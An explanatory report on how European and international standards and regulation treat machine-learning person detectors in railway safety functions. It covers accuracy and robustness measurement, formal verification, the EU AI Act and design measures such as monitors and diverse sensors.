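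The draft keeps the four unsolved problems from the 2023 text but drops a sentence saying that only industries without rigorous software verification were building AI into their products and processes. The deletion suggests that the drafters see the field changing.

iTeh Standards gives 25 April 2027 as the publication date. The drafters' caution is reasonable, because a better grade would be worth little if assessors had no agreed way to check the work behind it. But it also means that EN 50716 has to wait for other committees. The likeliest source of a method is the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series on AI in safety functions, which is itself still in draft.

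### Other work by standards committees

CENELEC's railway committee, TC 9X, has a working group on AI. DIN's *Survey Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists it as WG 38, with DKE/K 351 as its German mirror committee. Judging by its name, the group presumably surveys the subject and advises TC 9X, which would need a separate project to write a standard. This may be a good time for a research team to contact the group, since a list of needs is easier to influence than a finished draft.

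There is less sign of activity at the international level. BSI lists only one IEC project for its subcommittee on railway AI, IEC 63452, which is on cybersecurity. IEC TC 9 may well be waiting for the general AI committees or for CENELEC.

The engineering association IEEE has already published a railway standard on a different AI topic, large models that help with design, construction management, operation and maintenance. The standard, IEEE 3473-2026, is titled *Technical Requirements for Large Scale Artificial Intelligence Models for Rail Transit* and includes requirements for robustness, stability and data security. IEEE authorised the project in May 2024 and approved the standard on 25 September 2026.

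A railway could use IEEE 3473 to compare systems that answer maintenance questions. The standard's published scope doesn't mention SILs, safety cases or obstacle detection, so it is unlikely to help get a person detector approved.

### The French authority's conditions

EPSF's 2023 note is more specific about what a manufacturer would have to prove. EPSF admits that it has no expertise in machine learning. It wrote the note to start a discussion between machine learning specialists and railway safety experts, and the conditions in it represent only EPSF's own position. They are still valuable because few authorities have publicly explained what would persuade them to approve a learned component.

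The note sets four requirements and adds a list of questions that EPSF could not answer:

| Requirement | Some of the open questions |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer must determine and demonstrate the accuracy of each output within stated conditions of use | How can it show that the training data represent reality? How many tests are enough? |
| Someone must monitor the accuracy over time | Should the certificate come up for review at regular intervals? |
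| After an accident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the component did | Which data should the train record? Is it enough to stop the component learning before it enters service? |
| People must have the skills and tools to judge the output critically | What training do they need? Can the component recognise when conditions are unsuitable? |

EPSF uses "accuracy" to mean that the output is correct and arrives in time to be useful. A detector that recognises a person too late for the train to stop is therefore not accurate.

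EPSF illustrates the first requirement with a camera system that sorts images into six categories: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock and smoke. The train brakes for a human, an animal, a tree or a rock. If the system detects smoke, the train accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because a fire beside the track could spread to a train that stopped there.

If this system mistakes a person for a deer, the error is harmless because the train brakes for both. If it mistakes a person for an empty track, the train doesn't brake, and if it mistakes a person for smoke, the train speeds up. These three errors would count equally in an overall accuracy figure. EPSF concludes that the safety case needs separate figures for how reliably the system recognises that there is no obstacle and how reliably it recognises that an obstacle is smoke.

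Researchers often report how well a model sorts images into all its categories, but for a train, only the mistakes that lead to the wrong action matter. This distinction is useful to anyone writing a standard test method. EPSF's conditions also require the manufacturer to justify its choice of measure. A research team whose measure reveals failures at dusk could offer it for this purpose.

The second requirement exists because a detector can get worse even if its software doesn't change. Sensors age, and a railway might fit windscreens with a different tint or install a new type of signal that doesn't appear in the training images. Conventional software also depends on its surroundings, but its developers can usually state the assumptions it relies on. Developers of a learned component may discover an assumption only when it no longer holds.

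The third requirement can be met only if investigators have the exact version of the component that was running and the data it received. EPSF wants manufacturers to stop the component from learning before the train enters service and to store the input data in a robust recorder, like an aircraft's black box. This would rule out a detector that keeps adjusting itself while the train is in service. The manufacturer could still improve the detector by retraining it elsewhere, but would have to treat the new version as a change to the train.

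A year later, EPSF staff repeated the four requirements in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* (Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, 2024) and added that formally proving a learned component's accuracy seems difficult with current techniques. They therefore assume that the safety case will be partly statistical. Under EN 50716, developers have to show that they worked in the right way, but EPSF also wants an error rate for the results. An assessor would learn more about the detector from the error rate, but it is extremely hard to prove at the levels in the SIL table.

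### Why the AI Act reaches trains only indirectly

Most of the AI Act's rules for safety components don't apply directly to trains. Annex I lists EU product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in products under Section A, such as medical devices. Section B mainly contains transport laws, including Directive (EU) 2016/797 on the interoperability of railways.

Article 2(2) lists the parts of the Act that apply to products under Section B. In the original 2024 text, reproduced by ETO AGORA, these were the rule for classifying systems as high-risk, some amendments to other EU laws and an article on reviewing the Act. The list leaves out Articles 9 to 15, which cover subjects such as risk management, data and accuracy. A person detector can therefore count as a high-risk AI system even though its manufacturer doesn't have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

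Those requirements can apply to trains through railway law. The Act adds a paragraph to Directive 2016/797, which appears in the European Commission's online text of *Article 106*. Under that paragraph, the Commission must take the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act into account when it sets objectives for, or adopts, a TSI concerning AI systems that are safety components. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 106*.

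The duty falls on the Commission and affects manufacturers only when a TSI changes. The phrase "taking into account" also leaves the Commission some freedom to adapt the requirements to railways. For example, it could let manufacturers use the risk assessments they already make under Regulation 402/2013 and add only what is specific to AI.

The Commission doesn't have to consider Article 17, on quality management, because it is in a different section of the Act. EN 18286 supports that article, so a train manufacturer that follows the standard may well improve its procedures but gains no legal advantage for the train.

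The European Union's 2026 reform, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, kept this arrangement and also lets member states allow companies to test high-risk AI from Section B products in real conditions, to check it against Articles 8 to 15. A member state must first adopt a framework with safeguards and notify the Commission. The manufacturer of the driverless train could use such a test to collect evidence on a real line before the TSIs contain any rules on AI, though it would still have to comply with railway law.

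The reform also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I together. The text refers to the whole annex, so this should include railways. The Commission must make the request "without undue delay", but there is no date for the standards.

The legislators went further for machinery than for rail. The reform moved the EU's machinery law from Section A to Section B, which puts machines in a similar position to trains. In return, the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery law, including those on quality management and reporting serious incidents, and the new rules should apply by 2 August 2028. For the other laws in Section B, the regulation's recitals say only that corresponding requirements will follow "in due course".

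### What the rail supply industry wants

The industry had asked for much of this a year before the reform. In a July 2025 statement, UNIFE (2025) argued that railway law should deal with AI in trains because it already requires thorough safety checks. UNIFE also wanted railway-specific AI standards, with ERA's involvement. The new duty to request joint standards partly meets this request, although it doesn't mention ERA.

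UNIFE also asked for a 24-month pause in applying the AI Act because the standards were late. The reform granted a shorter postponement. This makes little difference for main-line trains, because the postponed rules don't bind them directly.

The TSIs don't cover metros and trams. UNIFE complained that this excludes them from the special treatment in Article 2(2), even though their safety functions and purchasing procedures are similar to those of main-line rail, and it wanted the same approach for both. The amended article still applies only to products covered by a law in Section B, so a manufacturer that sells the same detector for a regional train and a tram may have to follow two sets of rules.

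UNIFE represents the companies that would pay for additional checks, so its preference for existing railway law is unsurprising. Its argument is strong for brakes and signalling, where that law has been applied for decades, but weaker for learned components. The TSIs had no requirements for these components when EPSF checked, EN 50716 advises against them, and the common safety method leaves the manufacturer to work out its own evidence.

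The industry's concern about timing is more convincing. According to UNIFE, up to seven years can pass between signing a contract and getting a new type of train authorised, and production typically continues for another seven to ten. The trains then run for more than 30 years. A manufacturer that signs a contract at the end of 2026 may have to choose its detector before the next TSI, the joint standards or a revised EN 50716 is ready, and could still be delivering trains of that type in 2043.

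## Which methods for measuring and testing AI models have been standardised?

A manufacturer that must choose its detector before the railway standards are ready can still measure it with SC 42's general methods. These cover how often a model is right, whether it stays right when its inputs change, and whether its data are good enough to rely on.

### Classification performance

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) covers models that sort inputs into classes. Suppose a detector labels each image of a track "person" or "clear", although a real detector would also have to locate the person in the image. Labelling an image of a person "clear" is a false negative, or miss, and labelling an empty track "person" is a false positive, or false alarm.

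Four measures follow from counting these outcomes:

- Accuracy is the share of all images that the detector labels correctly.
- Precision is the share of its "person" labels that are right.
- Recall is the share of the images with a person that it labels "person".
- The miss rate is the rest of those images, or 1 minus recall. TS 4213 defines a miss but has no separate term for the miss rate.

Suppose a manufacturer tests two detectors on 10,000 images, of which 100 show a person. The last column is for software that labels every image "clear".

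| | Detector A | Detector B | Always "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found | 60 | 95 | 0 |
| People missed | 40 | 5 | 100 |
| False alarms | 20 | 295 | 0 |
| Empty track labelled correctly | 9,880 | 9,605 | 9,900 |
| **Accuracy** | **99.4%** | **97.0%** | **99.0%** |
| Precision | 75% | 24% | Undefined |
| Recall | 60% | 95% | 0% |
| **Miss rate** | **40%** | **5%** | **100%** |

Detector A has the best accuracy but misses 40 people out of 100. Software that never reports anybody is more accurate than detector B. This happens because almost all the images show an empty track, so accuracy depends mostly on how the software classifies those images. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with an app that claimed to detect skin cancer with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never found any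 could score about as well.

TS 4213 recommends against comparing models by accuracy unless the classes are reasonably balanced. It offers several alternatives, including the Fβ score, which combines precision and recall:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A larger β gives more weight to recall. With β = 2, detector A scores 0.63 and detector B scores 0.60. With β = 3, A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.74. The specification supplies the formula, but the manufacturer chooses β, which in this case determines which detector scores higher. That choice reflects a judgement about how many unnecessary emergency stops are worth accepting to avoid hitting one person.

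TS 4213 is stricter about how to run the test. India adopted the text unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TS 4213 : 2022* (2023) distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). Test data must not overlap with training data, and developers must not use it to tune the model, but preventing subtler leaks of information is only a recommendation. For example, if a manufacturer films one volunteer walking along a track and puts alternate frames into the training and test sets, no image appears in both. The detector may still do well because it has learned to recognise that volunteer.

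The specification also warns about "channel effects", where a model learns how the data were collected instead of what they show. If all the images with people come from a test track and all the images without people come from normal service, the detector may learn to recognise the test track instead of people.

TS 4213 also recommends checking whether a difference between two models could be due to chance. The McNemar test does this using only the images on which the models disagree. If a new version of the detector finds eight people that the old one missed, but misses five that the old one found, chance could easily explain the difference. Manufacturers should report whether they ran such a test, along with the source, size and composition of their data. An assessor can ask for this information but can't fail a manufacturer under TS 4213 for leaving it out.

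A full international standard is due to replace the specification. The draft, which ISO/IEC put out for enquiry in 2026, adds methods for models that predict quantities, group similar items or make recommendations.

### Robustness under changed conditions

A detector with a low miss rate on clean images may do much worse with rain on the lens. SC 42's ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with this problem for neural networks, and describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No real system can do this, so Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, ask of any robustness claim which aspect of performance has to stay stable and against which changes. For the train, a useful answer might be that recall must stay stable in rain, at dusk or under vibration.

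Part 1 of the series, a technical report from ISO/IEC (2021), sorts the methods for assessing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods involve running the network on many inputs and counting the failures. Formal methods involve proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set. Empirical methods rely on experience with the system, for example in field trials. Part 2 covers formal methods and Part 3 covers statistical methods, but no part is devoted to empirical methods. This is unfortunate for railways, because railway engineers would probably find trial runs the easiest evidence to judge.

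Work on Part 3 began in August 2023. ISO/IEC list the enquiry vote as closed and the standard as still under development. The draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for the vote describes several methods.

The simplest way to test robustness is to measure how far performance drops when conditions worsen. If the detector finds 98 per cent of people in daylight and 91 per cent at dusk, the drop is seven percentage points. The manufacturer must set a limit before the test, and the detector counts as robust if the drop stays below it. However, a useless detector that finds 60 per cent of people in daylight and 59 per cent at dusk would pass with a limit of five points, so the drop is only meaningful alongside the miss rate.

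A more targeted method uses pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. The manufacturer could photograph the same person in the same spot and light, once in a pale coat and once in a dark one. If the detector finds the person only in the pale coat in 60 of 1,000 pairs, it fails on 6 per cent of them. The draft cites CheckList, a 2020 method by Ribeiro and colleagues for language software, which adds typing errors to sentences and checks whether the output changes. A research team with a measure for dark coats could present it as another test of this type, without needing a new standard.

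Random testing rarely finds failures that occur once in a million inputs. For these, the draft refers to a 2019 method by Webb, Rainforth and Teh that approaches the failures in stages. At each stage, the program keeps the tenth of its inputs that come closest to changing the decision, then generates new inputs near them. If reaching the failures takes six stages, their estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This estimate covers only the variations that the tester has chosen to simulate, so it isn't the probability of a failure on the line.

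The draft includes two other methods, based on how well the data separate into classes and on the geometry of the network's outputs. It recommends them only for comparing networks with each other.

Its requirements for the test as a whole may be more useful to an assessor. If the manufacturer divides the operating conditions into parts, the detector must meet the limit in each part, so good results at noon can't compensate for bad ones at dusk. The manufacturer must also test meaningful combinations of changes, such as dusk and rain together. After the train enters service, the manufacturer must regularly collect new data and repeat the assessment, more often if the risk is high. This would help meet the French railway authority's demand for monitoring over time.

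### Proving that a decision is stable

Part 2 of the series is about proving robustness, whereas statistical tests can only show that a network handled the inputs somebody tried. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2022) concentrates on local robustness. A network is locally robust at a particular input, for a distance e, if it assigns the same class to every input within that distance. In the draft's example, the network must still recognise an image of a car when the image is rotated by any angle up to five degrees.

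Take a very small model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which calculates the score

s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5

and reports "obstacle" if s is above 0. For the input (0.6, 0.4), the score is 1.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the model reports an obstacle.

If each input can change by at most e, the score falls most when x₁ decreases by e, which lowers it by 3e, and x₂ increases by e, which lowers it by another 2e. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.5 − 5e, which is above 0 as long as e is below 0.1. This proves that the model will report an obstacle for all of the infinitely many inputs within that distance. At e = 0.1, the input (0.5, 0.5) gives a score of exactly 0, and the model no longer reports an obstacle.

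A formal method can end in a proof, a counterexample such as (0.5, 0.5), or no conclusion. An inconclusive result can arise from the way a program analyses a larger network. A common technique, a simple form of abstract interpretation, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and passes them on to the next layer. If the lower bound of the final score is above 0, the proof is valid.

The bounds ignore relationships between neurons' values. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each pass on x, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is x − x, which is always 0. But the program treats the two values as independent, so it calculates a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1. If the network then adds 0.5 and reports an obstacle for any score above 0, it always reports one. The program can't prove this because its calculated range,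 −0.5 to 1.5, includes scores below 0.

In a deep network, each layer starts from bounds that are already too wide and usually widens them further. Loose bounds never lead to a false proof, but they can make it impossible to prove something true. One remedy is to write formulas in terms of the original inputs for as long as possible, so that terms such as x − x cancel.

Solvers, another group of methods in Part 2, can avoid the loose bounds by working through separate cases. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. Once a solver assumes which neurons pass on their values, the network reduces to simple formulas like the one above. Fifty such neurons have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, more than a quadrillion. Solvers can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the work can still become unmanageable for a large image network. According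 to the draft, formal methods can have problems with scale.

Even a successful proof covers only small changes to one image and doesn't extend to the next image. It also shows only that the decision stays the same, not whether it is correct, so a detector that labels everything "clear" would pass. Changing a pale coat to a dark one is hard to describe as a small change, because it alters many pixels by a large amount.

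Global robustness, which covers all possible inputs, would be more valuable. According to the draft, it is easier to specify where each input has its own meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance. A single pixel has no meaning of its own. On the train, formal methods may therefore be better suited to a small network that uses speed and distance to decide when to brake than to one that recognises people in images.

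### How verification research reached Part 2

Researchers were trying to verify neural networks for years before SC 42 took up the subject, and the work accelerated in 2017. *Formal methods and software engineering for DL* (2019) lists several papers from that year, including Ehlers's method for piecewise linear networks and one in which Kochenderfer and colleagues at Stanford tried to prove robustness against deliberately misleading inputs. A later survey, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), includes the 2018 paper on symbolic intervals, a method that keeps formulas so that terms like x − x can cancel.

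SC 42's draft uses the same concepts. Its list of abbreviations covers piecewise linear networks, binarised networks (whose internal values have only two possible levels) and the main kinds of solver researchers had applied to them.

Numalis, a French software firm, says its chief executive, Arnault Ioualalen, edits all the documents in the ISO/IEC 24029 series and also works on the European robustness requirements in JTC 21. Numalis sells Saimple, a tool that analyses the robustness of AI models, so it benefits if standards call for such analysis. The countries still have to accept the text, but an editor who stays with a series for years can do a lot to shape it.

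In August 2021, *AI at work* (2021) still listed Part 2 as a proposed technical report. By the following summer it was a draft international standard, and members voted on it from 12 July to 4 October 2022. ISO/IEC (2023) published the finished 23-page standard in August 2023. The techniques from 2017 had taken about six years to reach a full standard, which is quick for this field.

European adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2 seems to have been dropped between draft and publication. The British consultation draft, BSI's *Draft BS ENISO/IEC 24029-2* (2022), has "EN" in its number, but the published British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023* (2023), does not. In November 2025, Tamponi and colleagues found that Part 1 was still the only international document on robustness that Europe had adopted.

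The draft's contents also include no common file format for stating what a tool should prove. Researchers have developed one outside ISO and IEC. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) describes the latest version, which precisely defines the mathematical meaning of each statement and covers other properties as well as robustness. The developers of several leading tools have promised to support it, and the organisers of the field's annual competition planned to use it in 2026.

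A common format would let an assessor use a different tool to check the manufacturer's claim about a network. Researchers have also proposed a standard format for proof certificates. A small, simple program could then check the proof, so the assessor would not have to trust the complicated program that found it. Both formats would be good candidates for a later edition of Part 2, once enough laboratories have used them.

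### Data, bias, testing and explanations

SC 42's other documents on measurement and testing are at different stages:

| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Measures of data quality | International standard, 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias in AI systems | Technical report, 2021 |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treatment of unwanted bias | Technical specification, 2024 |
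| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Testing AI systems | Technical specification, November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | In preparation since April 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Quality of systems that generate text from prompts | In preparation |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Explainability | Technical specification, 2025 |

The data quality measures quantify properties of a dataset, such as the share of images with a complete label or how closely the mix of images matches reality. Suppose 200 of a manufacturer's 40,000 images of people show someone in a dark coat at dusk, which is 0.5 per cent. If such encounters also make up 0.5 per cent of encounters with people on the line, the dataset represents them in the right proportion. But 200 images may be too few to train the detector for this situation or to test it reliably. A manufacturer may need to collect far more images of rare and dangerous situations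 than a representative sample would contain, and then correct for the extra images when it calculates an overall miss rate.

Measures of bias compare a model's results for different groups, such as adults and children, or people in pale and dark coats. If a detector misses 2 per cent of adults and 6 per cent of children, the gap in recall is four percentage points. A small gap does not show that the detector is safe, because a manufacturer could close the gap by making the detector worse for adults. The assessor would do better to look at the highest miss rate for any group. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) surveys standards for self-driving vehicles and includes the report on bias.

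The ISO/IEC (2025) testing specification adapts ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an established series on software testing, to AI. Testers choose test methods based on the system's risks. For the train, they would spend more effort testing for missed people than for false alarms caused by plastic bags. An assessor can then check whether the test plan fits the risks, though a sound plan can still end in a bad result.

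Red teaming means trying to make a system fail. To test a camera on a train, members of a red team might lie down between the rails, wear clothing that matches the ballast or carry a large umbrella. The planned ISO/IEC guidance covers setting goals, running the exercise and reporting the findings, and is meant for all types of AI. A red team looks for failures rather than sampling normal operation, so the number of failures it finds doesn't give a miss rate. Its findings are more useful for choosing situations to add to the statistical tests. ISO/IEC says the project on generated text will build on this guidance, but that project has little relevance to the train camera.

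Explainability methods are meant to show why a model produced a particular output. Some mark the parts of an image that most influenced the decision. If the marked area for a person detector covers an orange safety vest but not the person wearing it, the engineers know that they need more images of people without vests. According to the draft of Part 3 on robustness, such methods call for caution because each explanation is valid for only one input and a person has to interpret it. An engineer who looks at 20 sensible explanations may trust the detector more than the evidence justifies.

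### Who decides how good is good enough?

None of these documents sets a maximum miss rate for a person detector, and with good reason, since a single limit would be dangerously loose for some uses or needlessly strict for others. In the earlier train calculation, someone was on the track once in every 1,000 hours, and the detector could miss one person in 10,000. If fences reduced these encounters to one in 100,000 hours, a detector that missed one person in 100 would be equally safe. For a shop that only wants to count visitors, missing one in ten might not matter.

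Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that setting the limit is a value judgement as well as a technical one, because it determines which errors people have to tolerate and who bears the risk. Because standards bodies tend to avoid such questions, the researchers expect the European standard on accuracy to help providers follow a proper procedure but leave the hardest choices to the providers themselves and eventually to the authorities.

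The history of the methods probably contributes too. Machine learning researchers mostly want to know whether a new model is better than the last one. TS 4213 opens with such a comparison, between a model with 97.8 per cent accuracy and the best earlier one, which reached 96.2 per cent. That is enough for a research paper, but the assessor has to decide whether one detector is safe enough for one train, and the better of two detectors may still be too dangerous.

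The objection is that this leaves the assessor without a criterion for passing. Two manufacturers could measure the same miss rate by the same method, set different limits and both declare success. Tamponi and colleagues warn that generic robustness standards leave providers too much to interpret, which can lead to arbitrary choices. Like Galisai, they propose adding standards for each field to the general ones. They also propose a shared online collection of methods and benchmarks, which could change faster than a standard.

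The draft of Part 3 partly answers the objection. It requires the manufacturer to set its limit before the test, base it on the particular use and on existing knowledge, and justify it in writing. The manufacturer therefore can't choose a limit to fit the detector's results. An assessor can also challenge the reasoning, for example by asking where the assumed number of encounters came from.

*Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes automated checks on generative AI. The provider declares how robust its system is and how much deterioration it will tolerate. Together these set a limit, which must be above a minimum for the field. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its detector passes 98 per cent of a robustness test and accepts a loss of three percentage points, which gives a limit of 95 per cent. If the minimum for railways were 96 per cent, the manufacturer would have to raise its limit, even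 if the detector had scored 97 per cent on the test.

This would stop manufacturers from setting lenient limits, but somebody still has to choose the minimum. The proposal suggests taking it from a published benchmark or, once there is one, a harmonised standard. A benchmark measures what current models can achieve, which may be well below what is safe on a railway. The railway standards don't yet contain a minimum for detecting people.

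## How do standards allow AI inside a safety function?

SC 42's measurement methods help an assessor find out how often a detector misses people, but not decide whether it should control the brakes. Engineers usually consult IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, on such questions. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, found no usable information on AI in that standard and no plans to add any in the revision then under way.

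SC 42 took up the problem with experts from SC 65A, IEC's functional safety subcommittee. In January 2024 this work led to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that engineers usually call TR 5469. It covers three ways of using AI:

- AI works inside a safety function, such as a neural network that recognises people and triggers the brakes.
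- Conventional safety functions guard a machine that AI controls. For example, a network chooses the train's speed to save energy, and ordinary train protection equipment brakes if the train goes too fast.
- Engineers use AI to develop a safety function, for example to draft code for the brake computer.

Railways have protected trains this way for decades, with a human driver in place of the AI. Train protection equipment compares the train's speed with the limit, regardless of who or what chose the speed. However, it can't detect a person on the track, so it can't guard against the detector's mistakes.

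### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts AI by what it does and by how well engineers can show that it is safe. The table applies the report's usage levels to a train. The levels are taken from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged Indian edition of the report.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
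| A1 | Part of a safety system, where it can make automated decisions | A network that recognises people and triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, without automated decisions | A network that looks for early signs of a fault in the brake computer |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A language model that drafts code for the brake computer |
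| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't | A language model that drafts code for a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A network that warns a driver about people ahead |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A passenger counter on a separate computer |

The network that only advises the driver is the hardest to place. It belongs at level C as long as the train is safe enough without the warnings. If the manufacturer relies on the warnings in its safety case, for example to justify a higher speed, the network becomes part of the safety function. Keeping a person in charge doesn't always help. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because it seems too cautious, not knowing there is black ice on the road.

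The technology classes group AI by how well existing methods can address its safety risks. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. A simple formula with a few parameters that an engineer can check would qualify. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no such methods are known.

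One component can contain elements from different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network could be in Class I because engineers can review them like any other code. The trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

For Class I, engineers can apply the existing standards at every usage level. For Class II, they must also meet extra requirements, except at level D. TR 5469 offers no solution for Class III at levels A to C. At those levels, the AI must have stopped learning before it enters service, as the French railway authority requires.

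Much therefore depends on whether the person detector is in Class II or Class III, and TR 5469 has no test that settles this. A manufacturer will argue that its extra methods are good enough for Class II, and a sceptical assessor can disagree. The guidance in EN 50716, the railway software standard, tends to support the assessor, since it describes problems with machine learning that existing techniques might not be able to solve.

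To make the case for Class II, developers look separately at how they acquire the data, how they train the model and how the model processes new inputs. For each stage they choose desirable properties, find methods that address them and set acceptance criteria. For the data, they might choose coverage of the ODD as the property, count the images for each combination of light, weather and clothing, and require at least 2,000 images of people in dark coats at dusk.

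An overall argument then has to connect these criteria to an accepted principle for judging risk. One that TR 5469 mentions is GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), which railway engineers already know well. It requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.

The approach has critics. In *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, Ladkin (2022) told fellow safety engineers that the drafters had "got the wrong end of the stick". Ladkin cited work by a Cambridge group showing that changing the order of the training data can produce networks that behave differently. A criterion for the dataset therefore can't establish how the network will behave, and developers have to test the exact version they install. The separate criteria for processing new inputs allow such tests but don't specify how many are enough. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2025) titled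 their investigation of the report *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*.

### From a report to requirements

TR 5469 only provides information, but its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is a technical specification and will set requirements. An assessor could then ask for evidence on each clause. CENELEC could also refer to the series in a later edition of EN 50716, which would give the railway committee the accepted method it says is missing.

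According to BSI's notice of the original proposal, *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, gaps in existing standards make it difficult for industries to adopt AI. The proposal was for a single document containing both requirements and guidance. In May 2024, the project became three documents, so readers will be able to tell the requirements from the guidance.

| Part | Content | Latest stage on record |
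|---|---|---|
| TS 22440-1 | Requirements | Registered as a project on 6 May 2024 |
| TS 22440-2 | Guidance | Registered as a project on 6 May 2024 |
| TS 22440-3 | Examples of application | Committee-draft ballot closed on 11 April 2026 |

The entries for Part 1 and Part 2 are probably out of date, because ISO/IEC is unlikely to have finished the examples before the requirements they illustrate. But the series was clearly unfinished in mid-2026. Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard*, a notice for a consultancy's webinar that June with a speaker from the working group, warned that the content could still change.

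Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, described the direction of the work in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* as the group was meeting in Sydney. The group wanted to bring functional safety management to AI developers, including managing requirements, tracking versions and proving that a concept is valid. Kindermann also expects the burden of justification to shift, so that engineers who would now have to explain using AI in a safety function may one day have to explain not using AI that could have prevented an accident.

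DIN says Part 1 is meant for use with the applicable functional safety standards. On a train, those would include EN 50716, which advises against machine learning at every SIL. A manufacturer that met every requirement in Part 1 could therefore still have to justify using a learned detector, though meeting them would make its justification much stronger. The German committee for Part 1 is DKE/GK 914, which handles functional safety in general, so a railway researcher who wants to influence Part 1 cannot rely on the railway mirror committee alone.

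### Relying less on the learned component

TR 5469 favors designing a system to stay safe when its AI fails over relying only on improving the AI. Engineers can do this in several ways, most of which predate current neural networks.

The simplest way is to add a monitor, a separate program that checks the learned component and takes over when something looks wrong. The term for this in EN 50716 is "safety bag". In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an influential version called Simplex, in which a complex controller does the normal work and a simple, well-tested one takes over while it can still recover the machine.

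A monitor works best when the network's output is easy to check. For example, if a network selects a train's speed, conventional software can compare that speed with the limit. But to check a network's output that the track is clear, the monitor must examine the track with its own detector.

The monitor's detector can have an easier task, though. Conventional software can use distance measurements from a laser scanner to check whether anything solid is between the rails. The software doesn't have to identify the object as a person, a deer or a fallen branch, because the train should brake for all of them. But the train might also brake for tall grass or heavy snowfall, and the scanner may not reach far enough ahead for a train at full speed to stop in time.

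Engineers can also limit what the AI can do. TR 5469 warns that simple limits may be so tight that the system does only what the limiter would have done without the AI. No railway would buy a train that ran at 20 km/h whenever the scanner couldn't confirm a clear track, even though it would be safe.

#### Conditions outside the ODD

Conventional instruments can detect some departures from the operational design domain. For example, they can measure rain and the train's position and speed. Other problems show up only in the camera images, such as mud on the lens or a kind of clothing missing from the training data.

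Developers can add software that compares each image with the training data and raises an alarm if the image looks unusual. Detecting unusual images is difficult because an image has many thousands of values, and each may be normal even when the combination is new. A network's own confidence score is not a safe substitute, because networks sometimes give wrong answers high scores.

In 2019, Michael Kläs and Lena Sembach of Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute, proposed a separate "uncertainty wrapper" that estimates how reliable a model is in the current conditions. TR 5469 includes the idea. For the train, a wrapper might use brightness and rainfall to estimate that the detector is wrong four times as often on a wet evening as at noon. The train could then slow down.

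These measures may not protect the person in a dark coat. Dusk may be within the ODD, and the software that searches for unusual images may not flag this one. If the network misses the person, only something that can detect the person independently will help.

#### Diverse channels

Suppose the train has a camera and a thermal sensor, each with its own software, and brakes if either detects a person. If each of these channels misses one person in 100 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. That is the rate required in the earlier calculation, which neither channel could reach alone.

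However, if heavy rain blinds both sensors in one encounter in 1,000, the train will miss at least one person in 1,000, no matter how good the channels are in dry weather. False alarms from the two channels also add up, because either channel can stop the train.

Experiments give good reason to doubt that separately written programs fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of 27 versions of the same program, written separately by different people. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two networks trained on the same images are likely to have the same problem.

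TR 5469 therefore suggests varying as much as possible, including the development teams, the training data, the rules for labelling images, the hardware and the sensors. A different sensor would probably help more than a second network in detecting people in dark coats, since a thermal sensor responds to body heat rather than coat colour.

### When stopping is safe

All these arrangements need a safe fallback for when the monitor raises an alarm or the channels disagree. Trains have an advantage because the signalling system keeps other trains out of a stopped train's section of track. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway has no such protection, and an aircraft can't stop in the air.

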